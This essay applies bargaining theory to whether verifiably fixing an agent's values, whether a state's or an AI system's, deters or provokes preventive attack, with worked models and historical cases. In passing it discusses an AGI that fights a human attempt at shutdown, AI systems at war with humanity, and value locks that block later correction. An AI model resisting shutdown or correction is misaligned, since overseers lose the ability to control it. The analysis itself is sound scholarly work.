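# Verifiably fixed values: when they reassure a rival and when they give it reason to attack

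## What does it mean to fix an agent's values, and why would a rival attack first?

An agent's values are whatever it ultimately tries to bring about. The agent may be a person, a government, an AI system, or an institution run by AI systems. Values usually change over time, and rivals plan around that. If an agent could prove that its values would never change, its rivals might have more or less reason to attack it.

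Suppose a country's neighbour grows stronger every year. The neighbour's government is content with the present border, but the weaker country fears that a later government might inherit an overwhelming army and use it. Some of the weaker country's generals therefore want to attack now, while they can still win. Proof that the neighbour's aims will never change would remove their main argument for attacking now.

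The same proof does harm if one fact is different and the neighbour's government openly wants a province of the weaker country, which it will be able to take in about ten years. So far the weaker country has preferred to wait, partly because by then the government may have fallen, or a younger generation may not care about the province. Once the weaker country has seen the proof, it knows that its neighbour may grow stronger but won't become friendlier, so the generals have a better case for attacking first.

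Most real rivalries mix these cases, since a government that is tolerable in some respects and objectionable in others can change in either direction.

### Values, locks, disclosure and verification

Values differ from power and from beliefs. A government that wants a province can gain or lose the army needed to take it without changing its values. If it wants the province only for its oil, and drops the claim on learning that there is none, only its beliefs have changed. *Value drift* is change in the values themselves, and it can be good or bad for a rival. A *value lock* is an arrangement that makes some or all of an agent's values very unlikely ever to change.

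A lock differs from *disclosure*, which means showing a rival what one's values are now. A government that publishes its secret war aims has disclosed its values but has not locked them. Engineers might lock an AI system's values by making it impossible to retrain, yet leave outsiders with no idea what those values are. *Verification* is the rival's own means of checking that a disclosure or a lock is real. Without it, the rival has only the agent's word, which a hostile agent would give as readily as a friendly one. The "proof" in the two cases above combined all three, so the weaker country knew its neighbour's values, knew that they would last, and could check both.

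Locking an agent's values does not commit it to any particular conduct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure countries that fear its AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to do something, or not to do it, in the future. The commitment is credible if adversaries believe the pledge will hold. A value lock might support such a pledge, but an agent whose values stay the same can still act quite differently once it has more power. For example, a country that wants its neighbour's province may want it just as much in ten years, but by then have an army strong enough to take it.

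### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

The generals in both cases are proposing a *preventive attack*, which is one made now because the attacker expects to be worse off if it waits. Preemption, strictly speaking, means striking first in the belief that the other side will attack within days or hours, whereas a preventive attacker may face no danger for years. In May 1954, a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that President Eisenhower consider bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious menace. That would have been a preventive war, and later that year Eisenhower approved a policy paper that rejected the idea. Writers on AI often blur the distinction. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligent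 AI, although a war fought to stop a rival from getting there would be preventive.

It is not obvious why a rational state would attack first. War consumes lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle about war. The point holds even if the war destroys little, and even if one side expects to gain more than it loses, because a settlement would still have avoided the losses. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares what the two sides are dividing to a pie. Fighting shrinks the pie, so there is usually some division of the larger, prewar pie that would leave each side with more. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not reach one of the settlements that both preferred to fighting (the *bargaining range*),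 not just that the attacker expected to gain.

Fearon gives two main answers. The first is that each state knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve and has a reason to bluff, so talking may not reveal which deals are acceptable. The second is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting, but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later and no higher authority can enforce it.

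Fearon illustrates the preemptive form with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Peace is therefore a bargain both would prefer to a fight, but without a sheriff neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that this logic often produces wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 thought that striking first gave a great advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

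He considers preventive motives more common and more important. A rising state that is still weak would gladly promise moderation to avoid an attack. Once it is strong, keeping the promise means passing up gains it could extract without a fight, because the other state will have to give way. The declining state can foresee this. The rising state may offer concessions now to make up for its later demands, but it can only hand over so much. If the coming loss of power is large enough compared with the damage a war would do, no present concession can make up for it, and the declining state does better to fight while it still can. It may do so even if it expects no invasion and fears only the terms on which it will have to live. Powell shows that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, also lies behind preemptive wars and wars over things such as strategic territory that themselves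 confer power.

The years before 1914 offer a historical example. Austrian and German leaders watched Russia's army grow and worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might well have wanted to promise not to press so hard there that they endangered Austria-Hungary. But nobody could have enforced that promise, and a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press harder whether or not it wanted conquest. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

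In Fearon's treatment of commitment problems, states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, yet preventive war still occurs. This is a problem for anyone who hopes fixed values will bring safety, because disclosure, verification and a complete value lock could at best create the conditions Fearon already assumes. He contrasts this with older theories in which states distrust each other because they cannot observe one another's motives or because they know motives can change. Disclosure that a rival can check addresses the first cause, and a lock addresses the second. But if the agent's values give it an incentive to exploit a stronger position, neither removes that incentive.

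That last condition matters because the rising state in the model always wants a larger share of whatever is in dispute. A neighbour may instead want nothing beyond its present border, and if the only worry is that it might later want more, a lock addresses that worry. Fearon's argument does not consider locks, but extending it this way explains why the two cases at the start differ.

Learning a rival's values can also bring war closer. Through the 1930s, British leaders were deeply unsure what Hitler wanted, and Britain and France made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As Britain became more certain of his aims, it became less willing to concede. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the Prime Minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Powell treats this as a type of war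 that begins when a state grows confident that it faces an adversary it would rather fight than accommodate. The episode is better evidence about the effects of disclosing values than of fixing them, since Britain learned what Hitler wanted at the time, not whether Germany's aims could ever change.

### Why AI raises the question

For most of history, nobody knew how to make a government's values permanent. Leaders die, and each generation of voters replaces the last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that points the other way, in which the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Foreign powers also intervene, as they did when they ended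 Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years.

They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove most of these sources of change. Such systems would not age, and an institution could copy them and store the copies in many places. It would then be possible to preserve detailed goals without loss and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

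Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if it was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Global value lock-in is the special case in which the values of all powerful actors narrow in this way and are very unlikely to widen again. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, gives a simpler version from a 2023 interview with Finnveden, that a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

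They do not use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, on which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change", because it requires one to say who is able to change what. That is hard to say of a system built to dislike certain changes. The difference hardly matters to a rival, since an AI system that could rewrite its values but will certainly never want to is as fixed, for the rival's purposes, as one that cannot. A rival's concern is otherwise narrower than theirs, because it is about one agent rather than a whole civilisation, and the agent's values need to stay fixed only for as long as the rival's own plans last.

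The proposed mechanisms begin with reliable storage. If an institution keeps many copies of a file, the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies, and more refined error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra space. Besides a written charter, the institution could preserve a digital mind. That mind could judge new situations, whereas we cannot ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined.

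Finnveden and colleagues add procedures for using what is stored, because storage alone does not keep an institution faithful to its goals. When a novel or high-stakes question arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI system, give it only the facts it needed, and ask what to do. It could also brief several copies in different ways and see whether the answers depended on the briefing. It would often reset systems doing routine work to an earlier state that testers had examined, and less-experienced copies would supervise systems that needed long experience. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could also judge the same question independently, and the institution would follow the majority. Voting removes drift that is effectively random, but it doesn't help if the same lesson pushes every copy in the same direction. This is one reason to have less-informed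 copies check the more-informed ones.

They have substantial doubts about this. Error correction protects data from damage, but not from changes that arise while a system is working as designed. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and if its goals are not separate from the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem not to be, learning may shift them. Goals also depend on concepts, whose meanings can change. An institution could respond by keeping its systems away from troubling arguments or, in the extreme, by halting philosophy and technological progress. Halting technological progress would be dangerous for an institution with an armed rival. Serious moral inquiry may also lead every inquirer to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to inquire could keep very different values.

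Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they concede that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They conclude that an institution could "more likely than not" eliminate, for practical purposes, any internal drift it wanted to. They also assume that developers can first give an AI system the goals they intend, which they consider an unsolved problem but probably solvable with enough time and effort.

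These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. The paper acknowledges that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not later revise. Its case for survival over millions of years also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which two rivals who can still hurt each other do not have. For such rivals, the paper supports only the more modest claim that AI systems could hold to a set of goals until something outside, such as a preventive attack, stopped them.

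AI might also ease commitment problems directly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that parties who disagree could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the military means to enforce it. That would fix the compromise without changing any party's values.

### Who the rivals may be

The most developed work on reassurance in this setting is about states. Patell and Guest consider the possibility that AI gives the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and to keep that position. They stress that such an advantage may be unattainable, but adversaries who feared one might still take preventive action. A state has no single mind, so its values are in practice the aims of whoever makes its decisions. Those aims can change when officials are replaced or come to want different things,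 which Patell and Guest call *type shift*. A value lock for a state would therefore have to bind future officials or transfer some of their decisions to AI systems.

The opposing sides may be humans and AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's approach to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, that can reason strategically, and that have roughly human-level power. The AI side might be one very capable agent, many identical ones, or a corporation or government made up of different systems. Goldstein leaves out AI systems dramatically stronger than humanity, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting and so have little reason to bargain.

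Two AI systems, perhaps acting for different owners, might also face each other. Applying the argument to them extends the work on states further, but fairly naturally, because the argument requires only two parties that want different things, can harm each other, and have nobody above them to enforce a deal.

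## When does fixing a rival's values remove the reason to attack?

A value lock can prevent an attack only if the rival's present aims are tolerable enough, and how tolerable they must be depends on how much harm a war would do compared with the harm the rival could do later. Patell and Guest provide most of what is needed to work this out, in a set of small games about a state that expects a decisive strategic advantage and wants to persuade an adversary not to attack first. Their games do not include a value lock, but their result on type shift shows what a lock would be worth once two gaps in the result are repaired.

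### The game

State A is developing powerful AI and will gain a decisive advantage unless state B attacks first. A is one of two types. A restrained A would gain nothing from using the advantage against B, while an aggressive A would gain V_D. Using it would mean violating B's sovereignty and perhaps ending B's existence as a state. The game has four steps.

1. Chance settles A's type. A knows the result, but B knows only the odds.
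2. A chooses whether to send a signal of restraint, and how large a cost m to attach to it.
3. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side c and ends the game, so A never gets its advantage.
4. If B has waited, A now holds the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation costs B an amount V_B, which is larger than c. If A holds back, B loses nothing.

B does best if it waits and A holds back, and worst if it waits and A exploits it. War falls in between. If B puts the chance of exploitation at h, it loses h × V_B on average by waiting and c for certain by attacking. Waiting is therefore at least as good as attacking when h is no greater than c/V_B. For example, if B would lose one-fifth as much from war as from exploitation, it can tolerate up to a one-in-five chance of exploitation.

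Much of what follows depends on that ratio. If B thinks exploitation would be twenty times as bad as a war, it will attack over a 6 percent chance of being exploited. Patell and Guest think a government that feared for its country's survival might accept even the risk of a nuclear war. But a nuclear war would make c enormous, so nuclear-armed states might tolerate a lot of danger before attacking one another.

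### Why a sunk cost cannot prove restraint

A might try to reassure B by doing something expensive that only a restrained state would do. A *sunk cost* is one that A bears at once and never recovers, whatever it does later. International relations theorists usually study such costs as a way for a state to show that it is willing to fight. Mobilising troops is the standard example, though it also improves the state's chances in a war. Patell and Guest instead study a state that wants to show that it will not use its strength, and they prove that a rival then learns nothing from sunk costs.

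Suppose the method worked. Restrained states would pay m, aggressive states would not, and B would attack only those that had not paid. An aggressive A that did not pay would be attacked and lose c. If it paid, B would leave it alone, and it would exploit its advantage for a net gain of V_D − m. It would therefore pay too, unless m were more than V_D + c. But a restrained A would pay only to avoid a war in which it would lose c, so it would never pay more than c.

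An aggressive state has more to lose from a preventive attack than a restrained one, because the attack would also stop it from exploiting its rival later. If A would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive A would gain 50 from exploitation, then an aggressive A would sacrifice up to 60 to avoid an attack and a restrained A only up to 10. An aggressive state would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would make to avoid an attack.

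Costs that A must pay later, whatever it does, fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest call these installment costs and give the upkeep of a foreign military base as an example.

The argument also applies to an offer to lock one's values, although Patell and Guest do not extend it that far. An aggressive A would lose nothing by fixing its existing aims, and it would avoid an attack if B took the offer as a sign of goodwill. Both types would be willing to make the offer, so B learns nothing from it about A's present values and can learn them only through disclosure.

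### What a forfeitable bond can do

Unlike a sunk cost, a bond is lost only if A exploits its advantage. The simplest kind is a public promise, where A stakes its reputation on keeping its word. Patell and Guest call this *tying hands*. A restrained A never forfeits the bond. An aggressive A holds back if what it would forfeit, m, is at least as large as what it would gain from exploitation, V_D. In that case, both types post the bond and B waits.

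B still does not know which type it faces, but it does not need to know if the bond is large enough. If m is smaller than V_D, an aggressive A will post the bond, wait until it has its advantage, and then exploit B and accept the loss, so B has to guess A's type again.

The condition is very demanding, because V_D is the value of dominating a rival outright. Patell and Guest doubt that losing reputation alone would come close to V_D. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest also cite a survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the political penalty for breaking a promise can make reassurances credible, so reputation probably has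 some effect. Material deposits, such as assets held in escrow, would not depend on voters or allies, but they too would have to be worth at least V_D.

In one special case, a bond does reveal A's type. Suppose an aggressive A fears that B might build powerful AI of its own and catch up if A leaves its advantage unused. If A considers that at least as bad as a war now, and the bond is at least V_D + c, an aggressive A would rather fight at once than post the bond. Only restrained states then post it, and B attacks the rest, so the bond prevents war only with restrained states.

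### The chance that a restrained state changes

All of these results assume that A's type does not change during the game. Type shift violates that assumption, and B may expect A to become more aggressive as it nears dominance, because nobody in A's government has ever handled so much power.

To see what difference this makes, Patell and Guest add a chance p that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gets its advantage. B has seen A's signal and takes A to be restrained. If B waits, it escapes harm with probability 1 − p and loses V_B with probability p, so waiting costs it p × V_B on average. Attacking costs c. B therefore holds back only if

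p ≤ c/V_B.

This is the same threshold as before, with the chance of a change in place of the chance of exploitation. If a war would be one-fifth as bad for B as exploitation, B will attack once it puts the chance of a change above one in five, even though it believes A is restrained today and A has given it no cause for complaint. A perfect lock on A's restrained aims would reduce p to zero and remove B's motive for attacking.

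The derivation does not quite work as it stands. Patell and Guest introduce p into the case where both types post a bond and neither exploits its advantage. The bond is then worth at least V_D, which is enough to stop an aggressive A. It would also stop a restrained A that turned aggressive, so B would have nothing to fear from the change. For p to matter, the bond must be too small to deter the government A ends up with. This could happen if A could never post a large enough bond, or if the new leaders want domination more than anyone expected when A chose the bond. Patell and Guest come close to this point when they remark that costs that were once sufficient may later fail to bind decision-makers. They also mention a possible model in which A's incentives themselves vary, but they do not build it.

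The calculation also overstates how confident B can be that A is restrained. It treats A as certain to be restrained at the start because A sent the signal. But aggressive states send the same signal, so seeing it should not change B's estimate of the odds that A is restrained.

### When a lock brings peace

Both gaps are easy to repair, though the repair goes beyond what Patell and Guest prove. Let r be the chance, in B's eyes, that A is restrained now. Assume that any bond is too small to stop an aggressive A, and that an aggressive A stays aggressive, which leaves aside for the moment any hope that it might soften. A will then be restrained when it gets its advantage only if it is restrained today and remains so. The probability of that is r(1 − p), and the chance of exploitation is

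1 − r(1 − p).

B waits if this is no more than c/V_B. When r is 1, the formula reduces to Patell and Guest's, so their threshold is correct if B has no doubt that its rival is restrained now.

Suppose that B is 90 percent confident that A is restrained now, that a restrained A has a 20 percent chance of turning aggressive, and that a war would harm B one-fifth as much as being exploited by A. If B waits, its chance of being exploited is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. This is above the 20 percent at which war and waiting would be equally bad for B, so B attacks. If A can prove that its values will not change, the chance falls to 10 percent and B waits. The proof prevents a war even though A gives up nothing and B learns nothing new about A's present aims.

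If B is only 70 percent confident, the same lock lowers the chance of exploitation from 44 percent to 30 percent, which is still too high to remove the reason to attack.

| What B believes about A | Chance of exploitation | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to be restrained, no lock | 0.28 | Attack |
| 90% likely to be restrained, lock | 0.10 | Wait |
| 70% likely to be restrained, no lock | 0.44 | Attack |
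| 70% likely to be restrained, lock | 0.30 | Attack |
| Certainly restrained, no lock | 0.20 | Wait, but only just |
| Certainly restrained, lock | 0 | Wait |

A lock removes only the danger that A's values will change. It does not reduce the chance that A is already aggressive, 1 − r, and if that chance alone exceeds c/V_B, no lock can make waiting worthwhile. If this threshold is 0.2, B must be at least 80 percent confident in A's present restraint before a lock can help. B must be 95 percent confident if the threshold is 0.05, which is closer to how a government might see a threat to its country's existence, and the lock in the first example would then no longer prevent an attack.

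In the 70 percent case, A needs to disclose its values as well as lock them. If A can show that it is restrained and will stay restrained, B has no reason to attack. If disclosure shows that A is aggressive, B attacks at once. Disclosure can therefore make war more likely overall. In the 90 percent case, a lock alone keeps B from attacking either type of A, but a lock with full disclosure leads B to attack in the 10 percent of cases where A is aggressive. B would still prefer disclosure, because war is less bad for it than being exploited.

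An imperfect lock can be enough. At 90 percent confidence, B will wait if the chance of a change is at most one in nine, so A only has to reduce it from one in five to that level. B can also have doubts about whether the lock is genuine. If a genuine lock would stop all change and a sham one would stop none, B will wait once it thinks the lock has a 45 percent chance of being real. A would probably need this margin for error, because Patell and Guest expect claims about AI systems to be extremely hard for an adversary to verify. At 80 percent confidence there is no margin, and B will wait only if the lock is perfect and B is certain that it is genuine.

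The game assumes that A will certainly get its advantage, but real adversaries might well doubt it. If B thinks A has only an even chance of getting it, every figure in the table halves. B then waits in the 90 percent case even without a lock. In the 70 percent case, the chance of exploitation is 0.22 without a lock and 0.15 with one, so this is now the case in which the lock determines whether B attacks. Doubt about A's future power can therefore make a lock unnecessary for a fairly trusting rival and sufficient for a more suspicious one.

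In the game, B also has only one opportunity to attack. If B could keep watching A and still attack successfully next year, it would have less reason to fight today over a change in A's aims that may never happen. The most important changes are those that come after B's last good chance to act, or that B cannot detect before then. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy would help, because regular contact gives B new evidence that A's aims have not shifted. But diplomacy cannot help with a change that happens once A is too strong to stop. A lock would have to last into that later period, though perhaps not forever, since B may expect to catch up eventually or gain some other protection.

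### When the danger is the next leader

A's values change by chance in the game, but in real states the change often comes with a particular successor, whom foreign governments can anticipate and whose chances of taking power they can influence.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how quickly a successor can undo an incumbent's work. President Obama described it as a permanent bar to an Iranian nuclear weapon. Donald Trump campaigned against it and withdrew the United States in May 2018. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) uses the episode to introduce a model in which a foreign power bargains with a country whose voters will choose between a dovish and a hawkish leader. In the model, a new leader can force a renegotiation only if the inherited deal is worse for that leader than no deal, because otherwise a threat to walk away isn't credible.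 In a numerical example where concessions range from 0 to 1, a concession of two-thirds leaves a dove better off than no agreement by 1/18 but a hawk worse off by 7/36. A dove would therefore sign that deal and keep it, while a hawk who inherited it could credibly threaten to leave.

*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) examines how the prospect of a new leader affects a rival's relations with the incumbent. It models crises between states whose successive leaders differ in resolve, roughly their willingness to fight. Only the leader knows his or her own resolve, and how a leader handles a crisis affects the chance of staying in office. A rival that has spent years learning about one leader may therefore have to start again with the next.

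*Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford 2012) models the fear of a worse successor directly, by letting new leaders renegotiate any settlement they inherit. If an incumbent would risk losing office by making concessions, and the likely successor is more resolute, the adversary may make concessions it would not otherwise need to make, to keep the incumbent in power. The fear of a hostile successor then leads to concessions rather than the attack one would expect from the type-shift argument.

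A later model, in *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018), reverses this. In it, a leader's own characteristics affect how well the state does in a war, so a change of leader also changes bargaining power. A decisive war can also protect a settlement from later renegotiation. Under these conditions, the foreign state may attack a dovish incumbent even though it knows the incumbent prefers peace. It fears losing its present terms when a hawk takes over, so it fights now to get terms the hawk cannot reopen.

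The attacker in Wolford's *Wars of Succession* is in much the same position as B in the first worked case. It does not object to the present leader's intentions, but fights because they may not outlast that leader. Together, the two models suggest that fear of change leads to war when B has no better way of dealing with it. B may prefer to make concessions if they can keep the dove in office, but it has a reason to attack if they cannot and a victory would settle the matter for a long time.

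Fixing the state's aims would remove that reason if the commitment bound successors as well as the incumbent and also covered whatever makes a hawk more formidable in war. If two leaders want the same province but one is a much better commander, the state's bargaining power will still change when the better commander takes office, even if its aims are fixed.

Wolford's 2012 model includes another reason for war that fixing values might remove. When concessions would endanger the incumbent and the likely successor is less resolute, the adversary may attack to bring the incumbent down sooner and bargain with the successor instead. If every successor were bound to the incumbent's aims and resolve, the adversary would gain nothing by removing the incumbent.

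However, an incumbent might not want such a lock. A dove whose successor frightens foreigners can get concessions from them because they want the dove to stay in office. Once the dove has proved that the next leader will be just as accommodating, they have no reason to keep making concessions. Wolford does not discuss locks, but it follows from the model that a government could lose by reassuring its rivals, even when doing so would make both sides safer.

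New leaders can also raise the risk of conflict when nobody expects them to be hostile. In *Same as the old boss*, Wu, Licht and Wolford examine the "turnover trap", in which new leaders have a reason to bluff about their resolve and foreign rivals have a reason to test it. Licht told Binghamton University that neither leader wants a costly conflict, but the rival is tempted by the concessions it might win from a weak newcomer, and the newcomer fears that looking weak once will mean giving way repeatedly. The researchers expected the trap to be worst for democratic leaders with no ties to their predecessor's supporters and for autocrats who inherit their predecessor's coalition. Among strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007, they found that disputes became less likely to escalate as leaders spent longer in office.

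That finding suggests a benefit of fixed values that does not appear in Patell and Guest's game. If each new leader were verifiably bound to the same aims and the same willingness to fight for them, a rival could apply what it had learned about the previous leader. Fixing only their aims would help less, because the rival is trying to find out how much a leader will risk, and leaders with the same aims may still differ in that.

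## When does it make an attack more attractive?

In the cases so far, an aggressive A stays aggressive. But real governments sometimes give up ambitions that frighten their neighbours, perhaps because a leader dies or the public tires of paying for them. A rival that expects such a change has a reason to tolerate a threat for now, and a lock removes that reason. Patell and Guest leave this kind of change out of their game, so the formulas below extend it and are not results they prove.

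### Change in both directions

A is *harmful* if it would exploit B once it had its advantage, and *harmless* otherwise. Let g be the probability B assigns to A being harmful now (1 − r in the earlier notation). As before, p is the chance that a harmless A turns harmful before it gets its advantage. The new quantity q is the chance that a harmful A turns harmless in the same period.

If nothing fixes A's values, B can end up facing a harmful A in two ways. A may be harmless now and get worse, which has probability (1 − g)p, or it may be harmful now and fail to improve, which has probability g(1 − q). The chance that A exploits B is therefore

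(1 − g)p + g(1 − q).

A lock that takes effect now rules out both kinds of change, so the chance becomes g. It follows that a lock makes B safer only if

gq < (1 − g)p.

The left-hand side is the chance that A's values would have turned good without the lock, and the right-hand side is the chance that they would have turned bad. B attacks when the chance of exploitation exceeds c/V_B, the harm of a war as a fraction of the harm of exploitation. A lock, even one that makes B safer, therefore changes B's choice only if c/V_B lies between the chance of exploitation with the lock and the chance without it.

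Suppose B puts g at 0.3 and p at 0.2. If q is 0.3, the danger from an unlocked A is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.35, and a lock lowers it to 0.30. If c/V_B is 0.32, B would attack A without the lock but not with it. If q is 0.6 instead, the unlocked danger falls to 0.26, while the locked danger is still 0.30. If c/V_B is then 0.28, B would wait without the lock but attack with it. B's view of A's present aims is the same in both cases, but in the second B thinks those aims are more likely to improve.

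Equivalently, a lock makes B safer if g is less than p/(p + q), the fraction of the time that A would be harmful in the long run if its values kept changing at these rates. So a lock helps B when A is less likely to be harmful now than it would be in the long run. The long-run figure is 0.40 in the first example, above the present 0.30, and 0.25 in the second, below it. If p is 0.2 and B puts the chance that A is harmful below one in six, a lock makes B safer however likely B thinks A is to improve.

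In both examples, the lock causes an attack only if c/V_B falls in a gap a few points wide. The gap widens as B becomes more suspicious. If g is 0.8, with p at 0.2 and q at 0.6, an unlocked A is dangerous with probability 0.36 and a locked one with probability 0.80, so the lock causes an attack whenever c/V_B is between those values. If B is certain that A is harmful, as with the neighbour that openly wants a province, the lock raises the probability of danger from 1 − q to 1, and B will attack whenever c is less than V_B.

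B's estimates of p and q are guesses about politics, and q is easy to overlook. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, complains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that many writers on AI predict breathtaking technological change but assume that hostility between Washington and Beijing will stay as it is. He points out that both countries will have new leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before anyone builds AGI. Anyone who assumes permanent hostility has set q to zero, and will conclude that a lock can never make B less safe. But B can't safely assume that q is large either, because if power corrupts, as Patell and Guest expect adversaries to fear, p will rise and q will fall as A comes closer to dominance.

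In the second example, A would do better not to lock its values, or at least not to let B find out. It might lock them anyway if its leaders cared more about preserving their cause than about avoiding a war. Patell and Guest warn that a technology for making AI systems respect sovereignty indefinitely could also fix malicious principles in them. B may therefore suspect an unannounced lock. If harmful and harmless governments are equally likely to have one, B attacks once it thinks a lock is more likely than not, because 0.28 is halfway between 0.26 and 0.30. A would struggle to dispel the suspicion because it would have to prove that none of its AI systems has such a lock, and Patell and Guest note that negative claims about AI are particularly hard to verify.

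### When disclosure is enough

A can also provoke an attack without a lock, by proving that its present aims are bad. With g still at 0.3, p at 0.2 and q at 0.6, the chance of exploitation is 0.26. It rises to 1 − q, or 0.40, if B learns that A is harmful, and falls to p, or 0.20, if B learns that A is harmless. The table compares disclosure and locking at two costs of war.

| What B can verify | Danger if A is harmful | Danger if A is harmless | Chance of attack when c/V_B = 0.28 | Chance of attack when c/V_B = 0.45 |
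|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0% | 0% |
| A's present values | 0.40 | 0.20 | 30% | 0% |
| A lock on unknown values | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

When c/V_B is 0.28, disclosure alone leads B to attack only if A is harmful, which has a probability of 30 percent. A lock alone leads B to attack whether or not A is harmful, because B can't tell which values A has fixed.

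When the cost of war is higher, at 0.45, B doesn't attack if it knows only that A's aims are bad, because they may improve. It also doesn't attack if it knows only that they are locked, because they may be good. It attacks only when it knows both. A government might therefore publish its aims without trouble, then provoke a war years later by making them permanent. Making them permanent first and publishing them later would be just as dangerous.

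*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* says that more openness about frontier AI would probably reduce the risk of war, but that a country might be more alarmed once it knew how capable its rival's AI had become. The essay also suggests that AI could greatly improve lie detection, which would let leaders show that they mean to keep the treaties they sign. Better lie detection would also expose a leader who meant to break them, and refusing the test would hardly help, since the other side would guess the reason.

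The same problem can arise between people and an AI system. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which a human authority either trusts an AGI or tries to shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI would get less from confrontation than from peace, it will cooperate when trusted. If it would get more, the only equilibrium is one in which the humans strike and the AGI fights, although both sides suffer heavy losses. An AI system that proved it would get more from confrontation would remove the humans' reason to trust it.

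The result is that stark partly because the game has a single round, so the humans can't observe the AGI for a year, or retrain it and check again. If they could, proof that it currently has a bad incentive would be a reason to correct it. They would have to choose between trust and a strike only if correction was impossible, as it would be if the AGI's values were locked.

Uncertainty can restrain an attacker as well as provoke one. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish notice of an English paper, says that not knowing what AGI will bring might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but that leaders may also avoid great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Disclosure and a lock would both make the danger clearer, which could remove a cautious leader's reason for holding back.

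### Degrees of disagreement

In most disputes, the two sides differ by degree, wanting more or less of something, rather than one being harmless and the other harmful. Their aims can also move a little closer together or further apart. Both sides' aims can be represented as points on a line, a distance x apart. Suppose that B's loss, once A can impose its wishes, is x², so that doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

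If A locks its values now, B loses x². If it does not, its aims will have moved by the time it gains its advantage. Let μ be the average movement towards B, and let σ² be the variance of the movement, which measures how unpredictable it is. B's expected loss is then

(x − μ)² + σ².

A lock gives B a smaller expected loss only if x² is less than this, which simplifies to

σ² > μ(2x − μ).

For example, let x be 4 and μ be 1, so the right-hand side is 7. If the variance is 9, B expects to lose 18 without a lock and 16 with one, so it prefers A's values fixed, even though it expects A to move closer without a lock. If the variance is 4, B expects to lose 13 without a lock, so it prefers that A stay free to change.

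If A is as likely to move away as to come closer, so that μ is zero, any unpredictability makes B prefer a lock, because B's loss is the square of the distance between them. If A starts at a distance of 4 and moves 2 closer, B's loss falls from 16 to 4, a decrease of 12. If A moves 2 further away, the loss rises to 36, an increase of 20. Since the possible increase is larger than the possible decrease, B would rather avoid the gamble.

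The expected movement is worth more to B when A's values start far from B's. With μ still at 1, the variance must exceed 19 for B to want to lock a rival at a distance of 10, but only 1 for a rival at a distance of 1. So B has most to gain from locking a rival whose values are already close to its own but change a lot and unpredictably.

However, harm can't keep growing with the square of the distance forever. A state can lose its independence only once, and a conqueror with an even more alien ideology may not make the loss much worse. Suppose B's loss can't exceed 16, and A, at a distance of 4, is equally likely to move 2 closer or 2 further away. Moving further away does B no extra damage, so B's loss will be 4 or 16, an average of 10, compared with a certain 16 if A's values are locked. If war would mean a loss of 12 for B, it will attack when A's values are locked and wait when they aren't.

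Without the ceiling, the same movements would give B an average loss of 20. If a war meant a loss of 18, B would attack the unlocked A but not the locked one. So the same unpredictability can make B want a lock or fear one, depending on whether things can still get much worse for B.

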